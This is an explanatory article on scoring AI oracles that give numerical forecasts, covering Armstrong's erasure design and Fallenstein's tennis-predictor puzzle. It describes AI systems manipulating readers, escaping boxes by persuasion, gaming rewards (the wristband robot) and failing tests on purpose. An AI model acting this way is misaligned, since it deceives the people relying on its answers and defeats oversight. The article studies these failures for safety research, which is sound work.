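# Scoring Rules and Erasure Events for Oracle AIs That Give Numerical Predictions

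## Oracles, scoring rules and forecasts that change what they forecast

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. For example, someone might ask what a company's shares will cost in three months, and the oracle would return a number. Numerical answers suit oracles because anyone can later compare them with what happened, and a designer can reward accuracy without knowing how the oracle reached its answer.

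People act on forecasts, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy can succeed either by foreseeing the outcome or by giving an answer that brings it about. An accuracy score rewards both equally. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed rewarding the oracle only in rare episodes in which nobody reads its answer. His proposal builds on the proper scoring rule, an older device from statistics that was not designed to handle forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

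### Why people wanted oracles, and why a box is not enough

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues for oracles by considering how people with different values would design a safe AI. If libertarians, communists and environmentalists each built an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, and the other groups would object to the result. If they each built a safe oracle instead, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The builder of an oracle therefore seems able to leave out most of the long description that human values require. The paper presents this argument only as a heuristic about how much a designer has to specify.

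The "box" is physical confinement plus a single text channel. The same paper describes its limits, citing games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would receive $10 if they kept the AI in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeepers to let him out in three of five games. Five games with such small stakes are weak evidence, but they do count against the idea that a text channel is inherently harmless. An oracle might also cause harm without persuading anyone. It might hand over a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or an economy might come to depend on its answers so heavily that nobody dares switch it off. Restricting its answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows persuasion, but the oracle can still steer events through the answers it gives.

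In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume perfect confinement, so that the AI can affect the world only through its answers. They also assume that at least one available answer would lead to the oracle's release, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward, without estimating how persuasive such a system would be. A design that works under these assumptions should also work for weaker systems.

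An oracle would try to escape only if it had something to gain outside the box. A less dramatic version of the problem can arise with nothing more than an ordinary reward for accuracy, because of how such rewards work.

### Paying for an honest number

Let F be a quantity that is not yet known, and let o be the number that the oracle reports for it. Once F is known, an automatic system gives the oracle a score S(F, o). The score is a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is highest when o = E(F), the oracle's true expectation of F. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. A constant score is proper but not strictly proper, because every report scores the same, so it gives the oracle no reason to work out the answer. For an event that may or may not happen, let F be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so that E(F) is the event's probability.

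Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for such rules. Take any strictly convex differentiable function g (a smooth curve that bends upwards throughout) and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

The formula has a simple picture behind it. Draw the curve g and the straight line that touches it at o. The score is the height of that line above the point F. In choosing o, then, the oracle chooses a tangent line, and the outcome fixes the place along the line at which it collects. Height along a straight line averages in the obvious way, so if μ stands for E(F), the expected score is the height of the line at μ:

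E[S(F, o)] = g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o).

A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the expected score equals g(μ) when o = μ and is lower for every other report. Where g has a second derivative, the slope of the expected score in o is (μ − o)g″(o), which is never negative when o < μ and never positive when o > μ, so this also puts the maximum at o = μ.

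With g(o) = o² the recipe yields

S(F, o) = o² + 2o(F − o) = F² − (F − o)².

The squared-error penalty, −(F − o)², is this score minus F². The two rules favour the same report as long as the report doesn't affect F, because F² is then outside the oracle's influence. If the report can shift F, it also shifts F², and the two rules can favour different reports.

How much does a false report cost? The loss, or *regret*, is the expected score of the true report minus the expected score of the one given:

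g(μ) − g(o) − g′(o)(μ − o).

In the picture, this is the vertical gap at μ between the curve and the line that touches it at o. For squared error, the gap is μ² − o² − 2o(μ − o) = (μ − o)², so a report that is off by δ lowers the expected score by exactly δ². An oracle that expects a share price of 100 loses 9 points on average by reporting 103, and 0.01 points by reporting 100.1.

The choice of g determines which errors are penalized most. With g(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the recipe gives the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast of p as log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. Under squared error, reporting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 is penalized as much as reporting 0.509 when it is 0.5, since both miss by 0.009. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for the miss near zero is nearly ninety times as large. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues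 (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is the negative of the loss with which developers train large language models. They also restate a theorem by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery that every proper rule for probability forecasts has this tangent-line form for some convex function. A designer who tries to fix the incentives by switching to another proper rule can therefore only change the convex function.

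All of this depends on two conditions. First, the oracle must be *episodic*, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current question. An oracle that also counted future rewards might accept a slightly lower reward now for an answer that made later questions easier. Second, the oracle's report must not affect the outcome, but a forecast that people read and trust often does.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

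A *performative forecast* changes the probability of what it forecasts, because people act on it. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the stock market as their example. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that prices will rise, people buy and prices rise. If it had predicted a fall, people would have sold and prices would have fallen, so that forecast would also have been correct.

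Under squared error, the expected penalty for a report is the variance of F plus δ². Honest reporting eliminates the δ² term but not the variance, which reflects how unpredictable the world is. An oracle whose answers influence events can also reduce the variance by favouring answers that make the outcome more certain. Rubi and Johannes describe this as an incentive to make the world more predictable, and they note that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes a related remark about human affairs by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

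Let the *response function* f(p) be the true probability of the event once people have read the forecast p. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f is constant and the ordinary theory applies. If people do react, the true probability depends on the forecast, so there is no single true probability for the oracle to report. A forecast can still be *self-consistent*, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it, or f(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of f.

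Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty, meaning that the reported probability p should equal f(p), the probability of the event once p has been reported. They chose this standard because it lets readers use the forecast to plan. If p and f(p) may be far apart, a reader who sees "30 per cent" learns almost nothing about how likely the event now is. They acknowledge that the standard is modest, since ideally a very capable oracle would not consider how to influence the world at all. A proper scoring rule also does not reliably lead an oracle to a self-consistent forecast once people read what it reports.

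A self-consistent forecast, meaning a p for which f(p) = p, always exists if f is continuous. For a single probability, a plot of f(p) against p shows why. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so a continuous curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for more than two outcomes. If f jumps, there may be no such forecast. Suppose engineers will reinforce a dam only if the forecast chance of failure is 0.5 or more, and the dam fails with probability 0.9 without the work and 0.1 with it. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so the oracle cannot publish a correct one.

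There can also be several. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, while depositors read the paper and decide whether to withdraw their money. Their response function is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 0.3 would calm depositors a little, and the true chance would drop to about 0.25. A forecast of 0.75 would alarm them, and the chance would rise to about 0.77. But the newspaper could print 10 per cent or 90 per cent and be exactly right in either case. In one of those worlds the bank probably survives, and in the other it almost certainly does not.

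This weakens the original argument for oracles, which was attractive because groups with opposed values could all agree on what makes an oracle accurate. When several answers would be accurate, the oracle needs some other basis for choosing between them. Ideally it would pick the answer that is better for people, but Rubi and Johannes observe that this brings back the question oracles were meant to avoid, which is whose idea of "better" the machine should have. They prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its answer when choosing it.

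Multiplicity goes away if readers react mildly enough. If the slope of f always stays below 1 in size, so that moving the forecast by ten points moves the event by less than ten, then the curve can meet the diagonal only once. Take an event that has probability 0.4 if nobody reads a forecast of it. If people do read a forecast p, the probability becomes

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

Each extra ten points in the forecast adds five points to the chance of the event. A self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.3 + 0.5p, and the only solution is p = 0.6. An oracle that announces 0.6 will be right, and the event will be 50% more likely than if nobody had read the forecast.

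### How good AI forecasters have become

The slope in that example represents how much readers trust the forecaster. Few people change their plans because of a forecaster with a poor record, so the problem stays small until AI forecasts are good enough to act on, which happened during 2026.

Metaculus, a website where people and AI programs compete to forecast public events, runs a seasonal tournament called the Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). One tournament involves plenty of luck, but other bots also did well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the interim table of 20 August, in which bots held five of the top ten places.

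A steadier measure is Metaculus's comparison of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the latest round, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The gap is also small on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark. Harford gives scores of 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 68.9 for the typical "superforecaster" (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts), with the caveat that the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the machines answered different ones.

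Those contests mostly concern events. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports a trial of numerical forecasts. The startup, Samaya, estimated quarterly revenue or earnings per share for 50 large companies before they reported, and came closer than the analysts' consensus for 40 of them. For Verizon, it forecast revenue of $34.52 billion, the analysts forecast $34.77 billion, and the company reported $34.31 billion. The trial covered a single earnings season. It also shows that whether a forecast can affect the outcome depends on the exact question. The quarter had closed before Samaya answered, so its forecasts could hardly change what the companies had earned. But investors push share prices up or down according to whether the result beats the forecast, so an oracle predicting share prices would be forecasting something that published forecasts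 help to set.

It is harder to know how far people will let such numbers guide them. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the public would accept a figure like "11 per cent" more readily from a machine than from a human expert. Alexander also remarked on how cheap the figures had become, with one forecast taking five minutes and costing $8. Alexander then asked two commercial systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause that Alexander's own movement had committed its money to. They put the treaty's chances at 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander admitted to an "uh oh" moment but kept supporting the cause. A donor who trusted the machines more might have stopped giving, and the forecast would then have made the treaty a little less likely.

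AI systems have lagged on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Armstrong's remedy requires a conditional forecast, since it asks the oracle what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

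## The tennis predictor that gained by manipulating the player

Armstrong suggested asking that conditional question in reply to a puzzle about tennis. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had devised the puzzle as a small formal example of a predictor with a reason to manipulate people. *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of posts from a forum for the institute's research, describes both ideas. The index page *Oracle AI* dates Armstrong's reply to 6 February 2015.

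### Ten matches

A tennis player is about to play ten matches. Before the first one, a predictor predicts a win or a loss for each match, and it gets one point for every correct prediction. It chooses the predictions that give it the highest expected total. The player normally wins each match with probability 0.75, independently of the others. But the player looks at the predictions after the second match, and if all ten are losses, the player loses heart and is certain to lose the remaining eight matches.

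Any forecast with at least one predicted win leaves the player's chances alone. Calling a win then earns 0.75 points on average and calling a loss earns 0.25, so a forecast with k wins has an expected score of

0.75k + 0.25(10 − k) = 2.5 + 0.5k.

The best of these forecasts is ten wins, which scores 7.5. A forecast of ten losses scores 0.25 on each of the first two matches and 1 on each of the other eight, for a total of 8.5. A predictor that maximizes correct calls therefore announces ten losses.

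The predictor forecasts losses in the first two matches, even though it expects the player to win them, because a single predicted win would keep up the player's morale. It expects to score one point less on those two matches (0.5 instead of 1.5) but two more on the other eight (8 instead of 6). If the player never looked at the predictions, forecasting ten losses would have an expected score of 2.5, the lowest of any possible forecast.

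Manipulation raises the score only if it has a large effect on the player. If the discouraged player still won each later match with probability w, predicting ten losses would have an expected score of 0.5 + 8(1 − w), which exceeds 7.5 only when w is below one in eight. Even a proper scoring rule would not remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the predictor gives probabilities under squared error, and ten zeros discourage the player in the same way. Reporting 0.75 for every match has an expected penalty of 1.875, all of it due to the variance of the results. Reporting ten zeros has an expected penalty of 1.5, because the predictions are badly wrong about two matches and exactly right about the other eight.

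### One forecast in two places

Let p be the predictor's list of ten calls and O the list of results. Write E_p for an expectation worked out on the assumption that the player reads p. The predictor is then maximizing

E_p[score(p, O)],

and p appears in this expression twice. In the subscript it is a cause of the results. Inside the brackets it is the thing that the scorer compares with them. Fallenstein's proposal is to optimize only the second p.

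It helps to let the two differ, as if the player read one forecast and the scorer marked another. The expected scores are then:

| Forecast the player reads | Score of ten losses | Score of two wins, then eight losses | Score of ten wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten losses | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Any other forecast | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The original predictor can only compare cases in which the player and the scorer have the same forecast. For these three forecasts the scores are 8.5, 3.5 and 7.5, and it takes the 8.5. Fallenstein instead looks for a forecast p* that scores best in the row that p* itself creates:

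p* = argmax_p E_p*[score(p, O)],

where "argmax" means the p that makes the expression largest. Ten losses fails this test. Once the player has read it, two wins followed by eight losses would score 9.5 against its 8.5. That second forecast fails too, since a player who reads it doesn't lose heart, and ten wins would then score 7.5 against its 3.5. The same comparison eliminates every other forecast except ten wins, which passes.

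Fallenstein arrived at this condition through a looser one, in which the predictor assigns probabilities to its own possible outputs and picks the forecast that does best on average. Nobody has said where those probabilities come from, yet they can change the forecast. If the predictor gives itself more than a one in three chance of announcing ten losses, it will think a loss more likely than a win in each later match. It will then announce two wins and eight losses, even though it mostly expected to announce something else. The condition on p* requires the predictor to be certain of its output and also right about it. A program could meet this condition by trying all 1,024 forecasts and keeping those that pass.

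If the forecast is a probability and the score is strictly proper, the condition becomes the self-consistency condition from the previous section. When the event's probability is held fixed at f(p*), the best report is f(p*), so p* meets the condition only if f(p*) = p*.

### The machine on the Moon

To explain why this should remove the incentive to manipulate, Fallenstein imagined two machines, one on Earth and one on the Moon. The player uses the one on Earth. The Moon machine forecasts the same matches and can observe Earth but not affect it. The Earth machine has the Moon machine's source code, computes its answer, and prints it for the player. The Moon machine's forecast therefore reaches the player, but the Moon machine treats events on Earth as fixed when it compares possible answers, so it would change an answer only to match those events better.

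This works if the Moon machine follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what the action itself causes. Fallenstein noted that a machine following updateless decision theory would behave differently. Such a machine chooses as if it were also setting the output of anything that accurately predicts it, so it would consider that a different answer on the Moon means a different printout on Earth. It would announce ten losses, like the original predictor. The design's safety therefore depends on both how people score the machine and how it reasons about its own influence.

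### Too many answers, or none

Fallenstein suggested the condition as an idea worth investigating, not as a solution known to be safe, and acknowledged that in many realistic cases only manipulative forecasts might pass. A small change to the tennis problem causes trouble. If the player reads the forecast before the first match, and a forecast of ten losses brings about ten losses, then that forecast scores a perfect 10 in its own row and passes. A forecast of ten wins also passes. Fallenstein proposed settling such cases by an arbitrary rule such as dictionary order, which puts ten losses first if a loss is written as 0 and a win as 1.

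So comparing 9.5 with 8.5 exposes the manipulative forecast only because the forecast doesn't influence two of the matches. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a January 2023 post on related ways of training an oracle to disregard its own influence, similarly concludes that such an oracle could be safer if there is only one self-consistent forecast and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen self-consistent forecast is likely to be safe.

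A commenter on Fallenstein's post questioned whether a non-manipulative answer always exists. Suppose you ask someone to predict which of two boxes you will take, and you then take whichever box they name. Either prediction will be correct because it will decide what you do. The commenter thought the tennis problem was a less blatant case of the same problem, and that "non-manipulative" is undefined when the prediction helps cause the outcome.

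The objection seems right for the boxes, because both answers pass Fallenstein's test and the test gives no reason to prefer either. It is weaker for the tennis player, because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible forecasts leave the chance of winning at 0.75. That is a fairly clear standard for what the player would have done anyway, and the forecast of ten losses departs from it.

Someone who always takes the box that the predictor did not name creates the opposite problem, since neither answer passes. Fallenstein fixes this by letting the machine on the Moon choose a probability for each answer, while the machine on Earth makes an independent draw with the same probabilities. Some choice of probabilities always passes the test, for the same mathematical reasons that guarantee a Nash equilibrium in games (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing alone). In this case, each answer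 gets a probability of one half. The Moon machine's draw is then right half the time, but the answer printed on Earth is always wrong because the person reads it and takes the other box.

### Armstrong's scrubber

Armstrong thought the tennis problem had a much simpler solution. Each prediction passes through a randomized scrubber that has a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it. The predictor maximizes the expected correctness of its predictions *given that the scrubber erased them*. Rewarding it only when nobody reads the prediction would give it this goal. People still receive nearly every prediction, but their reactions don't affect what the predictor maximizes.

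If the scrubber erases the forecast, the player presumably wins each match with the usual probability of 0.75. (This is an added assumption, because Fallenstein's model does not cover this case.) The formula 2.5 + 0.5k now applies to every forecast, including the one with no wins. A forecast of ten losses scores 2.5 and a forecast of ten wins scores 7.5, so the predictor announces ten wins. It does the same in the altered problem where the player reads the forecast before the first match, which Fallenstein's condition could not settle. The question about the boxes also gets a definite answer, which is the box the person would take if no prediction arrived.

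The erasure has to be a real possibility for this to work as Armstrong intended. *Forum Digest* describes a companion post in which he proposed to define "what would have happened" by conditioning on a chaotic random event that the AI cannot influence. A scrubber that sometimes fires supplies that event. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, had instead used a model of causes and effects to work out the answer.

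Fallenstein's condition and Armstrong's scrubber give the same answer for the tennis player because a forecast of ten wins has no effect on the matches. They give different answers when every forecast has some effect. Take the event from the previous section, whose probability is 0.4 without a forecast and 0.3 + 0.5p once people have read the forecast p. Under a strictly proper score, Fallenstein's condition selects the self-consistent forecast, 0.6. Armstrong's predictor reports 0.4, and once people read that, the true probability is 0.5. Rubi and Johannes would class Fallenstein's predictor as a factual oracle, since it predicts the real world, and Armstrong's as a counterfactual one. Armstrong's predictor loses some accuracy about the world in which people read the forecast, but it has a single answer that does not depend on the forecast's effects.

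### A chain of oracles

A commenter who had discussed the scrubber with Fallenstein at a workshop thought it mostly worked, provided that people behave sensibly when they get a scrubbed prediction. But suppose a missing forecast alarms people so much that the event's probability becomes 0.9 instead of 0.4. The predictor will then report 0.9, which is accurate when the forecast is missing. When people can read the forecast, they have no missing message to worry about, and the true probability is 0.75.

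The commenter suggested a sequence of oracles. Oracle 0 outputs nothing. Oracle 1 predicts what would happen if oracle 0 took its place, so it is Armstrong's predictor. Oracle 2 predicts what would happen if oracle 1 took its place, and so on. In the alarmed example, oracle 1 reports 0.9, oracle 2 reports 0.75 and oracle 3 reports 0.675. The true probability after people read 0.675 is about 0.64, so oracle 3 is off by less than 0.04, while oracle 1 is off by 0.15. Each extra oracle halves the error because the response function has a slope of one half.

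A very long chain would approach a self-consistent forecast in this example, but the commenter did not want to take the limit, because subtle feedback loops would determine which forecast the chain reached when there were several self-consistent ones. In the bank run from the previous section, which has self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the chain drifts down towards 0.1 if the chance of a run without any forecast is 0.55, but climbs towards 0.9 if that chance is 0.65. The commenter therefore preferred to stop early, using oracle 3 most of the time and otherwise picking oracle 0, 1 or 2 at random, so that each prediction is about something that can actually happen. In the bank run, starting from 0.55, oracle 3 would report 0.52 and be off by only about two percentage points.

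Stopping early does not help when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast. Without a forecast, the engineers from the previous section leave their dam as it is, so oracle 1 reports a 0.9 chance of failure. Engineers who read this reinforce the dam, which cuts the chance to 0.1, so oracle 2 reports 0.1. Engineers who read that do nothing, so oracle 3 reports 0.9 again. Every forecast is wrong once the engineers have read it, and they reinforce the dam only if the forecast came from an odd-numbered oracle.

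## A numerical reward paid only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong's sketch of the scrubber did not specify who would score a forecast that nobody had read. He described the full mechanism two years later in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017), an early version of the paper he wrote with O'Rourke.

The paper treats the problem like one in cryptography. Alice asks the oracle questions, and Eve sees whatever Alice reads. If Eve learns a certain secret key, the oracle gets the highest possible reward. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to let the oracle out of its box. Alice needs accurate numbers, but she must not give the oracle a reason to hide the key in them.

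### One episode

1. Alice chooses a quantity F and specifies exactly how a machine can find its value later.
2. The oracle works out a number o, which stays inside the box for now.
3. A random device determines whether the erasure event E happens. Armstrong asks only that E be improbable; suppose its chance is 1 in 100.
4. If E does not happen, the oracle at once receives a reward of zero and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read o.
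5. If E happens, o never leaves the box. An automatic system waits until F has some value f, pays the oracle S(f, o), and ends the episode.

The order within step 4 matters because if Alice read the answer before the episode ended, an oracle that had given her the key could still receive its reward. Eve may learn the key, but only after the episode has ended, when she can no longer give the oracle anything in return.

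Alice could supply the value of F herself, but Armstrong warns that this would take great discipline, because she would have to enter the figure dispassionately during an erasure. After an erasure, she must also wait until the oracle has received its score before repeating the question, because her behaviour after an erasure is part of what the oracle predicts.

### Why the oracle reports E(F|E)

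Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o).

(E followed by brackets still means an expectation, and E alone is the erasure event.) The reward is zero whenever E fails to happen, so its expected value for a given report is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E, o].

With the tangent-line rule for S, this becomes

P(E) · [g(o) + (E(F|E, o) − o)g′(o)].

The report appears inside the conditional expectation E(F|E, o) because, in general, a report can change the outcome. Armstrong removes it with one premise:

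E(F|E, o) = E(F|E) for every o.

Nobody sees an erased answer, so it doesn't affect what happens afterwards, and μ = E(F|E) is the same for every answer o. The expected reward is P(E)[g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o)]. The bracketed part is the ordinary expected score of a forecaster whose true expectation is μ. It is highest at o = μ, so the oracle reports E(F|E).

Apart from that premise, the proof is routine. The premise is a claim about the world, and it can be false, for instance if people can work out the hidden answer.

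In the earlier example, the event has probability 0.4 if nobody reads the forecast, so the oracle answers 0.4. Under squared error, the self-consistent answer of 0.6 would lower its reward by 0.04 points in an erased episode and by nothing in any other. If 1 episode in 100 is erased, the expected loss is 0.0004 points. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected penalty for every error in the same proportion, so it does not change which answer is best.

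The rule built from g(o) = o² and the squared-error penalty differ only by F², which an erased report cannot influence, so Alice can use either one for a single question.

### Several answers from one erasure

Alice can ask m questions at once by adding up the scores:

R = I_E · [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

Each output appears in one score only, so the oracle does best by reporting the right conditional expectation for each question. The same erasure has to hide all the answers, because if Alice could read o₁ before the scorer marked o₂, the oracle might choose o₁ for its effect on F₂.

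Armstrong sets no limit on m, so a counterfactual oracle has plenty of room to pass on the key, and Alice's only protection is that the oracle gains nothing by doing so. His other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has to choose from a short list, which leaves it too little room to pass on the key.

She can also get conditional forecasts. If the oracle gives 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.3 for B, the probability of A given B is 0.4. Alternatively, she can reward the forecast only when B also happens. The reward I_E · I_B · S(F, o) leads to o = E(F|E, B) by the same proof, provided the report cannot affect B either.

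Armstrong applied this to a funding decision in *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. A funder has a million AI safety projects to choose from. The funder commits in advance that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund them for a year and compare the results. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently. Without the commitment, the oracle would have no comparison to predict. The incentive is still very weak. If the scorer rewards the oracle only when the named team is one of the two, and erasures happen 1 time in 100, the oracle can earn a reward in about one episode in 50 million.

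### The likeliest value, with its probability

Suppose X can take several values, and Alice wants to know which is the most likely and how likely it is. The oracle gives a pair (x, o), and the scorer checks whether X turned out to be x. Armstrong's reward is

R = I_E · S_g(I_{X=x}, o),

where S_g is the tangent-line rule built from g, and I_{X=x} is 1 if the oracle named the right value and 0 if it did not. He adds a condition that a single question does not need, which is that g must be increasing as well as convex.

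For a fixed x, the score is a proper scoring rule for the event X = x, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by setting o to the probability q of that event. That maximum is g(q), so if g is increasing, the oracle does best by choosing the most likely x.

Suppose the three possible values of X have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given an erasure. The table shows the oracle's expected reward in an erased episode for each value it could name, assuming it reports that value's probability correctly.

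| Value named | Probability | Expected score with g(o) = o² | Expected score with the squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

With g(o) = o², the oracle answers "the first value, with probability 0.5", as Alice wanted. With the squared-error penalty, it names the third value, which is the least likely. This is because the expected penalty is q(1 − q), the variance of the event, which is small when the event is rare. If Alice's list contained an impossible value, the oracle could name it with probability zero and incur no penalty.

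We cannot drop the F² term here, because F is now I_{X=x} and the oracle's choice of x determines which quantity is scored. Erasure doesn't help, because the oracle is picking an easier question, not influencing the world. The logarithmic rule has the same defect. Its expected scores for the three values are about −0.69, −0.61 and −0.50, so it also rewards naming the third.

### Acting as if nobody will read the answer

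This oracle can correctly put the chance that Alice will read its answer at 99% and still choose its answer as if she won't. It gets zero whenever she reads it, whatever it says, so those cases don't affect its choice. Similarly, someone holding a ticket that pays out only if it rains can plan how to collect the money without expecting rain. Armstrong avoided saying that the oracle believes nobody will read its answer.

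Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that the two descriptions lead to the same behaviour if the event is *unriggable*, meaning that nothing the agent does can change its probability. For example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent with accurate beliefs whose total reward is constant whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

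In general, let Z be an unriggable event, and let the agent receive a constant c if Z happens and an ordinary reward R if it does not. The expected value of a policy π is

c · P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) · V(π),

where V(π) is the expected R of an agent that is certain Z won't happen. Only V depends on the policy, so both agents rank policies identically. For the oracle, Z is the event that its answer gets through, and c is zero.

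The two agents respond differently to evidence. Armstrong's example is an agent that starts out believing a fair coin will land heads two times in three. If it studies the coin, it will correct its mistake. But an agent that knows the coin is fair and gets double rewards whenever the coin lands heads will keep acting as if the chance were two in three, however much it learns. The oracle's designer therefore doesn't have to worry that it will discover a deception, because this method doesn't rely on a false belief.

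Armstrong recommended this trick as a default precaution for every oracle, and several readers objected. One feared that a false belief about erasure would make the oracle less accurate on other subjects. That would be a fair worry if the oracle held such a belief, but it doesn't. Another asked why an oracle that acts as if nobody is listening would send any message. In the numerical design, it answers because its hidden number is scored.

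A third objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that an oracle acting as if its message was destroyed might then see people responding to the message. It should now act as if they have some secret way of reading it, and it may start using that channel to influence them. Armstrong largely accepted this. He argued that before the message goes out, a secret channel is too improbable to be worth planning for. Once the oracle has seen people respond, a secret channel is the main remaining possibility among the worlds where the oracle can still be rewarded. His answer was to switch the oracle off before then, so the shutdown in step 4 also stops it from seeing how Alice reacts.

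The oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, and this affects the numbers it gives. If Alice asks for the probability that anyone will read the answer, the oracle will report 0, even though its actual estimate is 0.99. She has to treat every number it gives her as a prediction about episodes in which the answer is erased.

Indifference can also be harmful. Fallenstein described an agent, built with a related trick, that cares only about worlds in which a one-in-10^100 event happens. It would bet everything it owned on that event against a businessperson's larger fortune, and it would almost certainly lose. An oracle that reports one number and owns nothing cannot make such a bet. But it is just as indifferent to the worlds in which people read its answer, so it has no incentive to manipulate readers or to avoid an answer that happens to do harm.

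### Keeping the erasure out of the oracle's reach

The design needs an episodic oracle and a scorer that the oracle cannot tamper with. Neither is easy to guarantee in a trained system. The design also assumes that the oracle cannot predict or influence E.

If the oracle can predict whether its answer will be erased, it has no incentive to be accurate in the answers that Alice reads. Suppose the random device is a computer program whose output the oracle can calculate in advance. The oracle gives its best forecast when it predicts an erasure, but nobody reads that forecast. Otherwise, every possible answer earns zero, so it has no reason to prefer an accurate one. The simplest precaution is to draw E after the oracle has committed to o, from a source that the oracle cannot compute.

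Influence over E is a different problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate it with a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands saying "18 AND OVER" and later serves drinks. It earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. A human checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if that guest's wristband was wrong. Half the guests are adults, and appearances are right two times in three. If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it averages about 0.50 points per guest. If it gives them to everyone, it averages 0.99, so it does that. This strategy works because the robot decides who gets the wristbands that determine its reward. One repair is to reward the robot only for guests whom the human checks. It then behaves as if a human were going to check everybody, and serves only those it believes are adults. This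 is the erasure design with the random check in place of E, and it works because the robot cannot influence who gets checked.

Suppose the oracle could influence E. Let s be its expected score in an erased episode when it answers as well as it can. Its expected reward is

P(E) · s,

and each unit of extra erasure probability is worth s. If s is positive, the oracle gains by making erasure more likely. If s is negative, it gains by making erasure less likely.

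The sign of s depends on which proper scoring rule is chosen. For the event with probability 0.4, the rule with g(o) = o² gives s = 0.16, while the squared-error penalty gives s = −0.24. Both rules lead the oracle to report 0.4 when it cannot affect P(E). But if it could double P(E) from 0.01 to 0.02, its expected reward would rise from 0.0016 to 0.0032 under the first rule and fall from −0.0024 to −0.0048 under the second.

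Adding a constant k to every score in erased episodes leaves a rule proper, since k does not depend on the report. It also changes the value of each extra unit of erasure probability from s to s + k. With k = 0.24, the squared-error oracle would be indifferent to erasure on this question. On a question about an event with probability 0.1, where s = −0.09, the same constant would make it gain from erasure. No single constant works for every question, because s depends on how predictable the outcome is. Unless E is unriggable, a designer probably does better with positive scores, because an oracle that causes erasures deprives Alice of answers, while one that prevents them avoids being scored and can tell her anything.

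Alice could give the oracle this influence by accident. Armstrong's set-up lets her run automated tests on an answer before deciding whether to receive it. Suppose she treats a failed test as an erasure and has the scorer mark the hidden answer. Under the rule with g(o) = o², an honest report of 0.4 that passes the tests has an expected reward of 0.0016. A report that is wrong by 0.2 and certain to fail them has an expected reward of 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, which is 75 times as much, so the oracle would fail on purpose. To prevent this, Alice can draw E independently of the tests and give a score only when E happens.

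### Two causal diagrams

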